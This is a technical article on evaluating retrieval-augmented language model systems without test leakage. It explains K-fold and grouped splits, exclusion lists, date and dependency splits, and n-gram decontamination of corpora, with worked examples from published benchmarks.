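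A benchmark's own questions can legitimately serve as a knowledge base if the question being tested is left out. For any one of GPQA's 448 questions, the other 447 are probably the closest thing available to past exam papers. A system that uses them to solve the remaining question has shown that it can use experience with similar problems. But the simplest way to build such a pool is to index all 448 questions at once, which puts every question in its own retrieval pool.

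## Splitting a benchmark so that no item is in its own retrieval pool

The remedy is K-fold splitting, which applies K-fold cross-validation, a standard statistical method, to the retrieval pool. Here K is the number of folds, because k already stands for the number of entries the retriever returns.

### The procedure

1. Shuffle the n items and deal them into K folds of equal or nearly equal size. Save the assignment, so that every system in the comparison uses the same folds.
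2. For each fold, build a pool from the items in the other K − 1 folds, starting from an empty store. Texts from outside the benchmark can go into every pool, provided the developer has removed copies of test items from them.
3. Freeze the pools. Answer each item using the pool that leaves out its fold, and write nothing from the test back into any pool.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong and average over all n items.

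As a formula:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ L(D(qᵢ; C₋f(i), k) ⊕ qᵢ) = aᵢ ]

f(i) is the fold that contains item i, and C₋f(i) is the pool built from the other folds. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer aᵢ and 0 otherwise. As before, D is the retriever, L is the language model and ⊕ is text concatenation.

If a benchmark of 200 items is split into five folds, each fold has 40 items and its retrieval pool is built from the other 160. If item 57 is in fold 2, the system answers it with the pool made from folds 1, 3, 4 and 5. Every item helps to build four pools and counts once in the score. If the system gets 26, 29, 24, 31 and 25 items right in the five folds, its score is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. The separate folds range from 60% to 77.5%, but chance alone often produces a spread that wide with 40 items per fold, so the best fold isn't evidence of what the system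 could achieve. The no-retrieval baseline doesn't need folds because it has no pool.

A mistake in the code, such as an old index left on disk, can put an item back into its own pool without any visible sign. To catch this, the developer can store with each entry e a list S(e) of the items it came from. Before the model reads anything, the program then checks that

S(e) ∩ F(i) = ∅ for every e in D(qᵢ; C₋f(i), k)

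where F(i) is the set of items in the same fold as item i. With three entries per question, the program checks 600 retrieved entries over the whole benchmark, and a single failure should stop the run. It is worth planting one forbidden entry on purpose to confirm that the check works. Because it compares identifiers and not content, it will miss a near-duplicate that sits in another fold.

### How many folds to use

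With more folds, each pool is larger, but there are more pools to build. The table compares the options for 200 items. The last column shows how many items the developer has to process if every pool is built from scratch.

| Design | Items scored | Items behind each pool | Pools | Items processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 160 to build and 40 to test | 40 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Two folds | 200 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
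| Five folds | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Ten folds | 200 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Leave-one-out (200 folds) | 200 | 199 | 200 | 39,800 |

In general, K folds give pools of n(K − 1)/K items and require processing (K − 1)n items.

The simplest design is to split the benchmark once, into a training part and a test part. *Memory Tax* (2026), a study of whether stored experience helps AI agents, does this on six benchmarks. The agents collect experience on the training part, and their memory stays frozen on the test part. This works well if the benchmark is large or comes with an official split. With 200 items, an 80/20 split leaves only 40 for testing, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

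With two folds, every item is scored, and building the pools takes no more work than building one pool from the whole benchmark, because each item goes into exactly one pool. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a system in which models attempt each task four times when building the pool. However, each pool has only half the material that the finished system would have.

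The usual advice is to use about ten folds. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026), which trains classifiers on a small dataset, gives the standard reasons: two or three folds leave too little training data, while leave-one-out can make results more variable because each test set is tiny. The second reason matters little here because the score averages over all 200 items however many folds are used. For retrieval, the main drawback of leave-one-out is the work of building 200 pools, though some knowledge bases don't require this.

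### Raw entries and distilled lessons

A raw entry, such as a solved problem or a reasoning trace, usually comes from one item. The developer can then get leave-one-out retrieval by indexing all 200 items once and, for item 57, hiding the entry that came from item 57. The filter has to run before the retriever picks the best k entries. If it runs afterwards and k is 3, item 57 gets two entries while other items get three.

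Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, use the same filter for a simpler lookup. They test how well a question's difficulty predicts whether a larger model would succeed where a small one fails. For each question, they find others of similar difficulty and calculate the share for which the larger model helped. They leave out the question itself because including its own label "would make the score partly be the label." *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses similar prompts to predict which prompts will make a model fail, and it excludes the whole held-out fold from the lookup.

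The filter fails for lessons drawn from many items. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that first attempts a set of training tasks. A language model then reads the successes and failures and maintains one shared list of insights by adding, rewording, upvoting or downvoting them. Each new insight starts with a count of two. Upvoting or rewording an insight raises its count, downvoting lowers it, and an insight is removed when its count reaches zero. The agent receives the whole list with every test task.

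If a test item is among the training tasks, its solution might lead the model to reword an insight that began with another item, or to cast the vote that deletes one. No entry on the list belongs to that item alone, so the developer can't remove its influence by hiding an entry. The developer has to rebuild the list without the item, in practice once per fold. Zhao and colleagues used four folds in all their experiments.

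Some entries look raw but are not. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, store tested corrections, such as replacing "age > 18" with "age >= 18" in a database query when the request was for people aged at least 18. Each record carries the identifier of its source task, and retrieval skips records from the current task. But each record also has a reuse score, which rises or falls according to whether the record helped on later tasks, and this score affects its rank. The store holds at most 200 records, so the tasks also compete for space. A test task used in construction would therefore leave traces in other tasks' records, where the filter would not find them. Pu and colleagues add a second rule:

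(T_build ∪ T_train) ∩ T_eval = ∅

No evaluation task may appear among the tasks that build the store or among those that train the component that selects records.

To tell the two cases apart, the developer can imagine the benchmark without item 57. If the pool would lose only one entry and stay otherwise the same, hiding that entry is enough. If any other entry would have a different text, score or rank, the developer has to rebuild the pool.

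If a model solves each item independently of the others, its 200 solutions can be reused for every fold, and rebuilding the knowledge base only requires running the distillation again. Zhu and colleagues can't reuse attempts this way because their agents look up lessons from earlier tasks while attempting later ones, so the attempts contain information from other items.

### What else has to stay inside the fold

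A clean pool is not enough if the test items have shaped the rest of the system. For each test fold, the developer should set the following using only the other folds, or using questions from outside the benchmark:

- The retriever, if it needs training, since its encoder can leak too. Five folds then need five trained retrievers.
- The prompts, including any worked examples in them. A developer who reads the system's mistakes on the test items and then adjusts the instructions has fitted the prompt to those items.
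- Thresholds, such as the minimum similarity an entry needs before the model sees it.
- The number of entries retrieved.

The last choice can change a comparison considerably. In a supplementary test, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of lessons for their own system and for ReasoningBank, which distils lessons from a model's successes and failures. With one lesson per task, their system led by 3.5 points (86.0 against 82.5). With three, it led by 9.3 (88.6 against 79.3), because their system improved while ReasoningBank got worse. Giving every method the same number of entries can therefore be unfair. Each method should have its own number, chosen without using the test items.

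Researchers who keep test folds out of training often still use them to choose settings. In *Loci Similes*, Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for finding places where later Latin authors echo earlier ones. They correctly train their retrievers and tune their thresholds on the training folds, but they compare model families, learning rates and other settings on the same five folds that supply their reported scores. This makes the best configuration look somewhat better than it is. If ten equally good configurations each had an independent random error of about one point, the best of the ten would on average appear 1.5 points too good. The real excess is usually smaller, because configurations tested on the same items tend to have correlated errors.

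### Nested splitting

Nested splitting also holds out a fold within the training part, so that the developer can choose settings there. For example, if fold 1 is the test fold, the developer can use only the other folds to choose between retrieving one, three or five entries.

1. Build a pool from folds 3, 4 and 5, which have 120 items.
2. Answer the 40 items in fold 2 with one, three and five entries, and keep the number that scores best.
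3. Build a pool from folds 2 to 5, which have 160 items, and use it with the chosen number to answer fold 1.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test fold.

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which trains classifiers to judge the steps of mathematical solutions, rotates five folds in nearly this way. One fold is used for testing, the next for selecting the network's settings, and the other three for fitting the model. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same proportions, with three folds for training, one for calibration and one for evaluation. Neither paper includes the rebuild in step 3. Skipping it takes less work but leaves a smaller pool for the test.

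A choice based on 40 items is unreliable. The fuller version uses each of the four remaining folds in turn in step 2, so the choice is based on 160 items. This requires ten extra pools, one for each pair of folds left out, because the pool built without folds 1 and 2 can help choose the settings both when fold 1 is the test fold and when fold 2 is. Trying a different number of retrieved entries requires no new pools, only answering the items again. Settings that change the pool's content, such as the length of the entries, need a new set of pools for each value.

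The chosen settings may differ between test folds. The score then measures the whole procedure, including how it chooses settings, rather than one fixed configuration. To deploy the system, the developer chooses the settings again using all the items.

It is often simpler to make every design choice in advance, using questions outside the test set. *FERN* (2026), a system that finds the right tables for questions about databases, chose its components with five folds on 3,000 training questions, following rules written down beforehand. One rule kept a ranking signal only if removing it lowered the score by at least 0.3 points. The rule for retrievers selected a pair that scored 98.4 over a trio that included keyword search and scored 98.3. The researchers used the trio anyway and reported that they had overridden the rule. Such a change does little harm when readers know about it, and this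 decision was still based on training questions.

### How much of a gain survives: τ²-bench

Zhu and colleagues tested the same methods with and without separate folds. They used τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agent must follow the company's rules and use its software to solve the customer's problem. The score is the percentage of tasks completed in a single attempt, averaged over the three domains. As with mathematics problems, the question is whether a task is in its own retrieval pool.

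The researchers compared four ways of building a store of lessons. In Direct Self-Reflection, a model attempts each task once and writes lessons from the attempt. ReasoningBank also uses one attempt but considers whether the model thinks it succeeded. RB-MaTTS, a variant, compares four attempts by the same model. In EDV, the researchers' own method, two models make two attempts each, a third model extracts lessons from all four, and only lessons that both of the first two models approve are added to the store. The construction process had no access to reference answers.

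In the main test, Zhu and colleagues built each store from all the tasks, froze it, and ran the same tasks again. A task could therefore retrieve lessons from earlier attempts at the same task, and they label these results as revisited tasks. For the second test, they split each domain at random into two halves, built a store from one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

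| Method | Tasks revisited | Two folds | Gain, revisited | Gain, two folds | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4 | 76.4 | | | |
| Direct Self-Reflection | 77.7 | 76.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 8% |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0 | 77.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 58% |
| RB-MaTTS | 82.3 | 81.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 80% |
| EDV | 86.6 | 85.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 85% |

Direct Self-Reflection loses nearly all of its gain on new tasks, while EDV keeps most of a much larger gain. In points, every method loses about the same amount, between 1.1 and 1.5. The scores on revisited tasks therefore rank the methods correctly and are roughly right about EDV, but they make Direct Self-Reflection look helpful when it does almost nothing on new tasks. Leakage of this size matters most for small gains, and many published gains from retrieval are small.

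The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, since all twelve scores (four methods in three domains) went down. But leakage may not explain all of it, because each two-fold store is also smaller, built from half as many tasks. A smaller store could lower the scores even if no task had ever been in its own store. It could also raise them, since Pu and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's score on held-out tasks first rose and then fell as it processed increasing numbers of other tasks, up to 200.

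A size-matched control would separate the two effects. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) had folds of different sizes and cut the training data for each one to 5,896 pairs, the size of the smallest. For τ²-bench, a control would need more test runs but no new stores. Zhu and colleagues tested the store from the first half on the second half, and they could also test it on the first half. Both tests would use the same store, so over the two stores together, the difference between own-half and other-half scores would measure the effect of having a task in its own store. The difference between the original revisited scores and the own-half scores would measure the effect of size. For now, the 1.1 to 1.5 points estimate both effects combined.

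Random halves can also put near-duplicates on both sides, which would make the two-fold scores too high. The next section deals with that problem.

Folds also don't protect against answers that are already in the model's weights. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) shows that frontier models can reproduce published chemistry measurements digit for digit without searching. It identifies four datasets on which a prediction score needs a separate check for memorized values. It also reports that models recall more when they reason longer, so an audit that allows little reasoning gives only a lower bound on memorization.

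### Memories that grow during the test

Some systems add to their memory during the test. After answering each item, they receive feedback and store what they learned. Each item's pool then comes only from earlier items, so no item is in its own pool, and folds may seem unnecessary.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, show why the resulting score is hard to interpret. They ran several memory methods through streams of benchmark items and measured both online accuracy, the share of items the system answers correctly along the way, and hold-out accuracy, the final memory's score on separate items that never enter it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) also separates the two, reporting success during construction as a statistic about the stream and testing the finished memory on a held-out set.

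The table gives the gains, in percentage points, from adding memory to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In APIBench, the model must write the line of code that calls a suitable machine-learning tool.

| Method | MATH500, online | MATH500, held out | APIBench, online | APIBench, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRAG (retrieves similar past items) | +4.4 | 0.0 | +2.5 | −6.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory (stores reusable procedures) | +0.2 | 0.0 | +9.4 | −2.8 |
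| G-Memory (links past items and insights in a graph) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +16.3 | −0.3 |
| ExpeL, one attempt per item | +4.8 | +2.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 |
| ExpeL, up to three attempts per item | +11.6 | 0.0 | +17.5 | +5.5 |

Most of the online gains shrink or vanish on held-out items. The held-out sets are small, with 280 items for MATH500 and 120 for APIBench, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why G-Memory's 16-point gain on APIBench disappears.

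Retries are a further cause of the result in the last row, because the online score reflects them as well as memory. In that version of ExpeL, the system gets up to three attempts at each item during the stream, and an evaluator with the reference answer reports whether each one was right. On held-out items it gets one attempt, and its 11.6-point gain on MATH500 falls to zero. The single-attempt version has a smaller online gain but keeps about half of it on held-out items.

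The final contents of the memory also depend on which items came last. Dong and colleagues tracked one held-out engineering question, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe, while ExpeL worked through 873 other engineering items. ExpeL's list of insights could hold 20. Early in the stream, when many items were about heat, the list included several relevant rules, and the model answered the pipe question correctly at four of the first five checkpoints. Then the stream moved on to electrical engineering, and new rules replaced the old ones. By the sixth checkpoint no rule about heat was left, and the model got the question wrong from then on. The solved examples it retrieved were as relevant as before, so the retriever did not cause these errors.

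Dong and colleagues used one fixed order for each benchmark and list this as a limitation. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, varied the order. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, ReasoningBank raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5-mini by 1.5 points in the default order but lowered it by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, so the memory starts with easy tasks, an advantage it would not have with real users. Even the 1.5-point gain was within the range of chance over three runs. Adding a memory also made repeated runs differ more in 17 of 24 comparisons, because a chance event early in a run affects everything the system stores afterwards.

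Task order can even change which method performs best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared methods that learn from five episodes and changed only the order of the episodes. One method came first in the original order, another in the reverse order, and a third in a mixed order. Starting with hard tasks is not always a disadvantage. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), ReMem performed well in both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders, with a 94% success rate in the latter.

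To measure how much a growing memory helps on new problems, an evaluator can combine shuffling with folds. For each fold, the system builds its memory from the other folds in several random orders, starting from an empty store each time. The evaluator then freezes each memory and tests it on the fold left out. Five folds and three orders require 15 builds. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) does this with a single split, shuffling the training stream and testing each final memory on the same programming problems. The online score is the right measure of learning during use, but it still needs several orders. *EASE* (2026) runs six orders of the same 120 household tasks, each from an empty store.

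Feedback on whether a task succeeded can also leak answers into the memory. Ye and colleagues told the model that writes the memories whether each task had really succeeded, because a model's own judgement proved noisy. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) uses a model's judgement instead, to keep the true labels out of the memory, and uses the benchmark's own check only for the score. *EpiCon* (2026) also keeps reference answers out of memory updates and out of the choice of final answer. True results are reasonable feedback if the system would receive them in use, as a programming assistant does when it runs a project's tests. It would not receive them on exam questions, where a memory that stores only confirmed solutions gradually accumulates correct answers that can be reused on later, similar items.

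## Keeping related items on the same side of the split

Assigning items to folds at random keeps each item out of its own pool but does nothing to keep out related items. If a benchmark contains both the problem about Mary's ten cookies and the version with 17, the two will probably land in different folds, so each will be in the other's pool.

Suppose each of n items has one near-duplicate, its twin. Wherever item 57 goes, its twin is equally likely to take any of the other n − 1 places, and n − n/K of those places are in other folds. The probability that the twin is in item 57's pool is therefore

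P = (n − n/K) / (n − 1)

The table gives the results for 200 items. The last column shows how much the twins would inflate the score in a milder case, where a fifth of the items have a twin and the system answers 60% of those items correctly without the twin and 95% with it.

| Design | Items behind each pool | Chance that the twin is in the pool | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 100 | 100/199 (50%) | 3.5 |
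| Five folds | 160 | 160/199 (80%) | 5.6 |
| Ten folds | 180 | 180/199 (90%) | 6.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 199/199 (100%) | 7.0 |

Using more folds gives each item a larger pool, but that pool is also more likely to contain the item's twin. In this example, moving from two folds to leave-one-out raises the score by 3.5 points even if the extra entries are otherwise useless, and a developer could easily mistake that rise for the benefit of a larger knowledge base. Leakage increases with family size. If every problem comes in four versions, an item has at least one relative in its pool 88% of the time with two folds and 99% of the time with five.

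### Relatives in real benchmarks

Near-duplicates are common even in benchmarks without exact duplicates. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets of factual questions that had been split at random into training and test sets. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators checked up to 50 training questions with similar answers for paraphrases. They found at least one for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Most paraphrases differed by only a word or two. For example, one test question asks who played Pink in "pink floyd the wall", and a training question asks who played Pink in "the movie the wall".

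Lewis and colleagues also built a system that finds the most similar training question and returns that question's answer, without any reasoning. The table compares it on Natural Questions with BART, a language model working without retrieval, and with the original RAG system. Each cell gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
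|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |

The copying system does almost as well as RAG on repeated questions but gets nothing right on questions with new answers. Its overall score of 26.7 doesn't show this difference. RAG searched Wikipedia, not the training questions, so the repeats could help it only through its weights. Copying is more like retrieving from the benchmark's own items.

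Related items are even more common when a benchmark contains several items generated from one source. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a library cataloguing benchmark made of documents written by language models. Several models each write a document from the same brief, which fixes the subject, genre, audience and other features. In a pilot with 600 briefs and eight models, splitting the documents individually put versions of 598 briefs on both sides of the split. This is nearly unavoidable by chance alone, because if 60% of the documents go into the training set and 20% into each of two other sets, as in the later data, all eight versions of a brief end up in the same set less than 2% of the time.

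Splitting by brief left none of the 600 on both sides. But 42,532 of the 62,899 documents in the released collection date from before Bommarito began storing the briefs and are still split document by document, so the guarantee covers only about a third of the collection. SHELF's retrieval test searches the training and validation documents, where another version of the same brief would be easy to retrieve because it shares all the query's labels. Anyone who generates benchmark items should store an identifier for each item's source from the start, because the source may be impossible to reconstruct later.

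Developers sometimes know about the overlap and accept it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CS-54K*, generated 54,076 questions from 14,474 papers on AI, set aside 4,050 for testing and used the rest for training. Questions about the same paper can fall on both sides of the split, so they legitimately claim only that training helps with unseen questions about a shared collection of papers, not with unseen papers. Two questions about one paper do not derive from each other, so neither strictly leaks the other's answer. But one may still give away part of the other's answer, for instance if one asks about the paper's method and the other about its results. To learn how a system handles new papers, an evaluator would have to split the questions by paper.

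### Grouped folds

The remedy is to put related items into groups and assign each group to a fold as a whole.

1. Link every pair of related items. Two items are related if they come from the same source document, template or author's problem set, or if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.
2. Form connected groups. If A links to B and B links to C, all three go into one group, even without a direct link between A and C. An item with no links is a group of one.
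3. Sort the groups from largest to smallest. Put each one in turn into the fold that has the fewest items so far.
4. Build, freeze and test the pools as with ordinary folds.

If g(i) is the group that contains item i, and f(i) is its fold as before, the rule is

g(i) = g(j) ⇒ f(i) = f(j)

The program check described earlier, which stops the run if a retrieved entry comes from the tested item's fold, now catches relatives as well.

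Links based on records of where items came from are the most reliable because they do not depend on wording. They would connect Mary's problem to the textbook question behind it, even though the two share almost no words. Similarity links find related items that the records don't connect, such as two authors' versions of the same old puzzle. Authors also reuse their favourite tricks, but linking by author needs more care, because if three people wrote most of a benchmark, it leaves almost nothing to split.

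Comparing solutions as well as questions helps identify related reasoning problems. Lewis and colleagues used similar answers to find possible paraphrases, which works for factual questions. In mathematics, answers don't reliably show whether problems are related, because the two cookie problems have different answers, 4 and 6, while many unrelated problems also have the answer 4.

### Choosing the similarity threshold

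If the threshold is too high, some near-duplicates remain unlinked, and with five folds about 80% of those pairs will be split across folds, which puts each item in the other's pool. If it is too low, unrelated items join into long chains. Consider five problems: ten cookies in three shapes, 17 cookies in three shapes, 17 socks in three colours, the number of socks someone must draw to guarantee a pair, and the probability that two random socks match. Each resembles the next, but the last does not involve the pigeonhole principle. Keeping connected groups together would still put all five in the same fold.

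A few false links can do a lot of damage. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 items, so a threshold that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs creates about 199 false links, or two per item on average. If these links fall at random, graph theory predicts that they will merge about 80% of the items into a single group, which is far too large for a fold of 40. With an error rate of 0.1%, there are only about 20 false links and the groups stay small. The change happens at around one false link per item, which corresponds to an error rate of

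p = 1 / (n − 1)

This is 0.5% for 200 items but only 0.04% for the 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam, so a threshold that works well on a small benchmark can fail on a larger one. Real errors mostly link items on the same topic rather than random items, so the first sign of trouble is often a group that covers a whole topic.

No automatic method sets the threshold reliably. Lewis and colleagues used human annotators because rules and paraphrase classifiers can miss duplicates and flag false ones. Their software made a deliberately broad shortlist of pairs, and people judged them. When two annotators judged the same 100 examples, they agreed on 93%. A developer with 200 items can do the same by listing each item's five nearest neighbours. This gives at most 1,000 pairs, few enough to check by hand, and the judgements can replace the threshold. For a larger benchmark, the developer can have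 people judge a sample of pairs at each level of similarity, then set the threshold so that few related pairs fall below it.

As with the other settings, the developer should choose the threshold before seeing any scores. A second run at a lower threshold then shows how much the choice affects the score. If the score barely changes, borderline pairs don't need much debate.

When a group is too large, it is best to check first any link that is the only connection between two clusters, because removing a false one splits the group. Sometimes a large group is real, for example because one template produced 90 of the 200 items. The fold with those 90 items then has a pool built from only 110, while the other folds have larger pools. The developer can report that fold separately, or keep a few of the 90 and drop the rest from the benchmark. Dividing the 90 between folds would again put related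 items on both sides of the split.

### Exclusion lists for individual items

If each entry comes from a single item, the developer can avoid chains by giving every item its own list of entries to hide. For item i, the system searches

Cᵢ = C \ E(i)

where C is the pool built from the whole benchmark and E(i) contains the item's own entry and those of its direct relatives. In the chain above, the ten-cookie problem would hide itself and the 17-cookie version but could still retrieve the problems about socks. Every pool also stays close to full size, with 198 entries for an item with one twin instead of the 160 that five folds provide.

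BRIGHT uses lists of this kind. Its data files identify any documents to exclude for each question, and its evaluation code drops those documents before ranking the rest. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) tests whether a retriever can find a sentence in the scientific literature that addresses, generalizes or illustrates a query sentence, and its exclusion list contains only the query sentence itself.

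Like the leave-one-out filter, exclusion lists work only for raw entries. Distilled lessons need grouped folds.

### Splits by date

Leaked information derives from the test item, so it cannot be older than the item. This suggests another way to build the pool, which requires no judgement about similarity:

Cᵢ = { e : t(e) < t(i) }

Here t(i) is the date when item i first circulated, which may be earlier than its official release, and t(e) is the date of the last change to entry e. If a model wrote the entry, t(e) should be no earlier than the cutoff date of the model's training data, because a model trained on the test item could include part of its solution in a trace for an older problem.

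The rule is simplest to apply when every item in the pool is older than every test item, as with the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems that Arabzadeh and colleagues used. If the pool consists of the benchmark's own items, the oldest item has nothing to retrieve, and the average item can retrieve from only half the benchmark. The rule also requires reliable dates, which a stored pool can have but a search engine's date filter often can't provide.

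A date rule prevents leaks but does not remove older problems that closely resemble the test problems. A new competition problem may be one from ten years earlier with different numbers, and the old problem would stay in the pool. A developer who makes a claim about unfamiliar problems should combine the date rule with exclusion lists.

Splitting by date can also guard against the model having learned test answers in training. Sharon and Hope trained retrievers on papers published up to September 2025 and tested them on papers published from January to May 2026, after every model in the comparison had been released. In pilot experiments, splits that ignored dates gave substantially higher scores, which Sharon and Hope consider consistent with the models having seen the test papers in training. Their test pool comes from the same months as the test queries, so it does not follow the rule that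 entries must be older than the test item. Ideally, a retrieval test on reasoning problems uses test items newer than the models and entries older than the test items.

### Splits by dependency

For theorem proving, logical order matters more than dates, because a proof may use only results that do not depend on the theorem being proved. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 98,734 theorems from the mathematical library of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every proof. A Lean proof can use premises (theorems and definitions) that appear earlier in the same file or in files it imports. LeanDojo determines which premises each theorem can use, and its retriever searches only those, which reduces the pool from 130,262 premises to an average of 33,160.

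The smaller pool also improved retrieval. With a random split, the top ten results included 38.4% of the premises the proofs needed when the retriever searched the smaller pool, compared with 36.2% when it searched the whole library.

Lean would reject a circular proof anyway, but proofs in ordinary language have no such safeguard. A pool made from a textbook may include a corollary that depends on the theorem the model has to prove. The model could cite the corollary, and a careless grader might accept the proof. The pool for each theorem should therefore contain only results that come before it in the book.

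Allowing a proof to use only theorems that come before it in logical order does not keep near-duplicates apart. Yang and colleagues show two neighbouring theorems about quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers, whose proofs are identical. The first comes earlier in the file, so the rule allows its use in proving the second. If the pool contained full proofs as well as statements, the model could copy the first theorem's proof to prove the second.

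To make copying harder, they created a second split in which every test proof needs at least one premise that no training proof uses. This is weaker than forming connected groups, because a test theorem can still share its other premises with the training set. But linking every pair of theorems with a shared premise would probably merge most of the library into one group, since some premises appear in proofs throughout it. The table gives the percentage of test theorems each system proved.

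| System | Random split | New premises required |
|---|---|---|
| tidy, a built-in Lean heuristic | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| Trained prover without retrieval | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| Trained prover with retrieval | 51.2 | 26.3 |

Yang and colleagues argue that random splits overestimate performance because models can memorize proofs of similar theorems. That is plausible, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much memorization helped. The heuristic has no training data to memorize, and its score still fell by 18.5 points, so the second split must also contain harder theorems. The score of the prover with retrieval fell only somewhat more, by 24.9 points.

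The gain from retrieval is more informative, because it compares two systems on the same theorems. It was 3.6 points on the random split and 3.1 on the stricter one. With 2,000 test theorems in each split, chance could easily explain the difference between these gains, so there is no sign that the gain depended on similar theorems in the training set. However, the two splits differ only in which theorems the prover trains on and which it is tested on. In both, the retriever could search every premise the theorem was allowed to use, so the experiment does not show what happens when related items are removed from the retrieval pool.

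### When grouping removes useful entries

Grouping related items can remove the entries that retrieval is supposed to find. For many of its mathematics questions, BRIGHT counts a solved problem as relevant if it uses the same theorem. A developer who linked items by theorem would remove those entries and might conclude that retrieval is useless. The rule for linking items should therefore depend on what the evaluation is meant to test. If it tests whether methods carry over to unfamiliar problems, it is reasonable to link items that share a template, a scenario or most of their solution, but not items that share only a theorem.

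Another option is to leave some overlap in place and check whether it affects the score. Kansal and Jha (2026) did this in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, using medical questions that each require the model to combine a chain of facts from a network, such as which drug treats which disease. The main text describes strict separation of training and test questions, including their entities, but according to an appendix, individual facts and entities were deliberately allowed to overlap so that the test covers more of medicine. For each test question, they measured the longest run of consecutive facts that also appeared in a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% with no shared facts and 78.4% with a run of three, and they found no clear trend in between.

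This is weak evidence that overlap is harmless. Only 1.0% of the 3,675 test questions, about 37, share a run of three facts, so the margin of error on 78.4% is more than ten points either way. Those questions also need chains of at least three facts, while questions that share none can have shorter, easier chains. In a retrieval test, comparing each question's result with a no-retrieval baseline would reduce the effect of this difference in difficulty, since both runs use the same questions.

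It is usually best to report scores both with and without relatives in the pool. Unlike the two Lean splits, both scores can use the same test items, so a difference in difficulty can't distort the comparison. With raw entries, the evaluator first hides only each item's own entry, then hides its relatives too. The pool barely changes in size, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from the relatives. With distilled lessons, the evaluator can compare random folds with grouped folds, keeping the number of folds the same and their sizes as equal as the groups allow. The random folds will hide some relatives by chance, so this comparison somewhat understates the relatives' effect.

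The two scores are useful for different purposes. Suppose that, among items with a close relative, retrieval adds 20 points when the relative is in the pool and 5 when it is not. A researcher studying unfamiliar problems should report the 5-point gain. If a company's library of past papers contains a close relative for a quarter of its users' questions, the company can expect a gain of about 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5, or 8.75 points, assuming retrieval helps with the other questions as much as it helps with these items when their relatives are not in the pool.

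## Removing copies of test items from a large corpus

Folds and exclusion lists depend on knowing which item each entry came from. A web crawl or a large collection of solved problems has no such record, so the developer has to find copies of test items by comparing the texts, a step called decontamination. Filters differ greatly in what they catch, and some miss word-for-word copies.

### Three measures of overlap

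Most filters count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The usual choice is n = 13, because two authors rarely write the same 13 words in a row by chance. A text of w words contains w − 12 runs of 13. If G(q) is the set of distinct 13-grams in a test question q, and G(d) is the set in a document d, a filter can apply one of three rules:

- Remove d if it shares any 13-gram with q.
- Remove d if its Jaccard similarity to q exceeds a threshold. Jaccard similarity is |G(q) ∩ G(d)| / |G(q) ∪ G(d)|, the shared 13-grams divided by all the distinct 13-grams of both texts.
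- Remove d if containment exceeds a threshold. Containment is |G(q) ∩ G(d)| / |G(q)|, the shared 13-grams divided by those of the question alone.

Suppose a 256-word passage contains a 60-word question word for word. The question has 48 13-grams, and the passage has 244, including all 48. Containment is 48/48, or 1. Jaccard similarity is only 48/244, about 0.20, because the denominator also includes the passage's other 196 13-grams. A filter with a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 would therefore keep this passage, while a threshold of 0.05 would remove it.

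For a word-for-word copy, with w(q) and w(d) as the lengths of the two texts in words,

Jaccard = (w(q) − 12) / (w(d) − 12)

The table uses this formula to find the longest text in which each filter would still detect the copy. The 17-word question is the coin problem from Arabzadeh and colleagues' trace corpus.

| Length of question | Jaccard of at least 0.8 | Jaccard above 0.7 | Jaccard above 0.05 | Any shared 13-gram, or containment |
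|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 17 words | 18 words | 19 words | 111 words | Any length |
| 60 words | 72 words | 80 words | 971 words | Any length |
| 150 words | 184 words | 209 words | 2,771 words | Any length |

Jaccard similarity works well for finding whole documents that duplicate each other, because the two texts are about the same length. A test question is much shorter than the web page it appears on, so containment works better for finding it.

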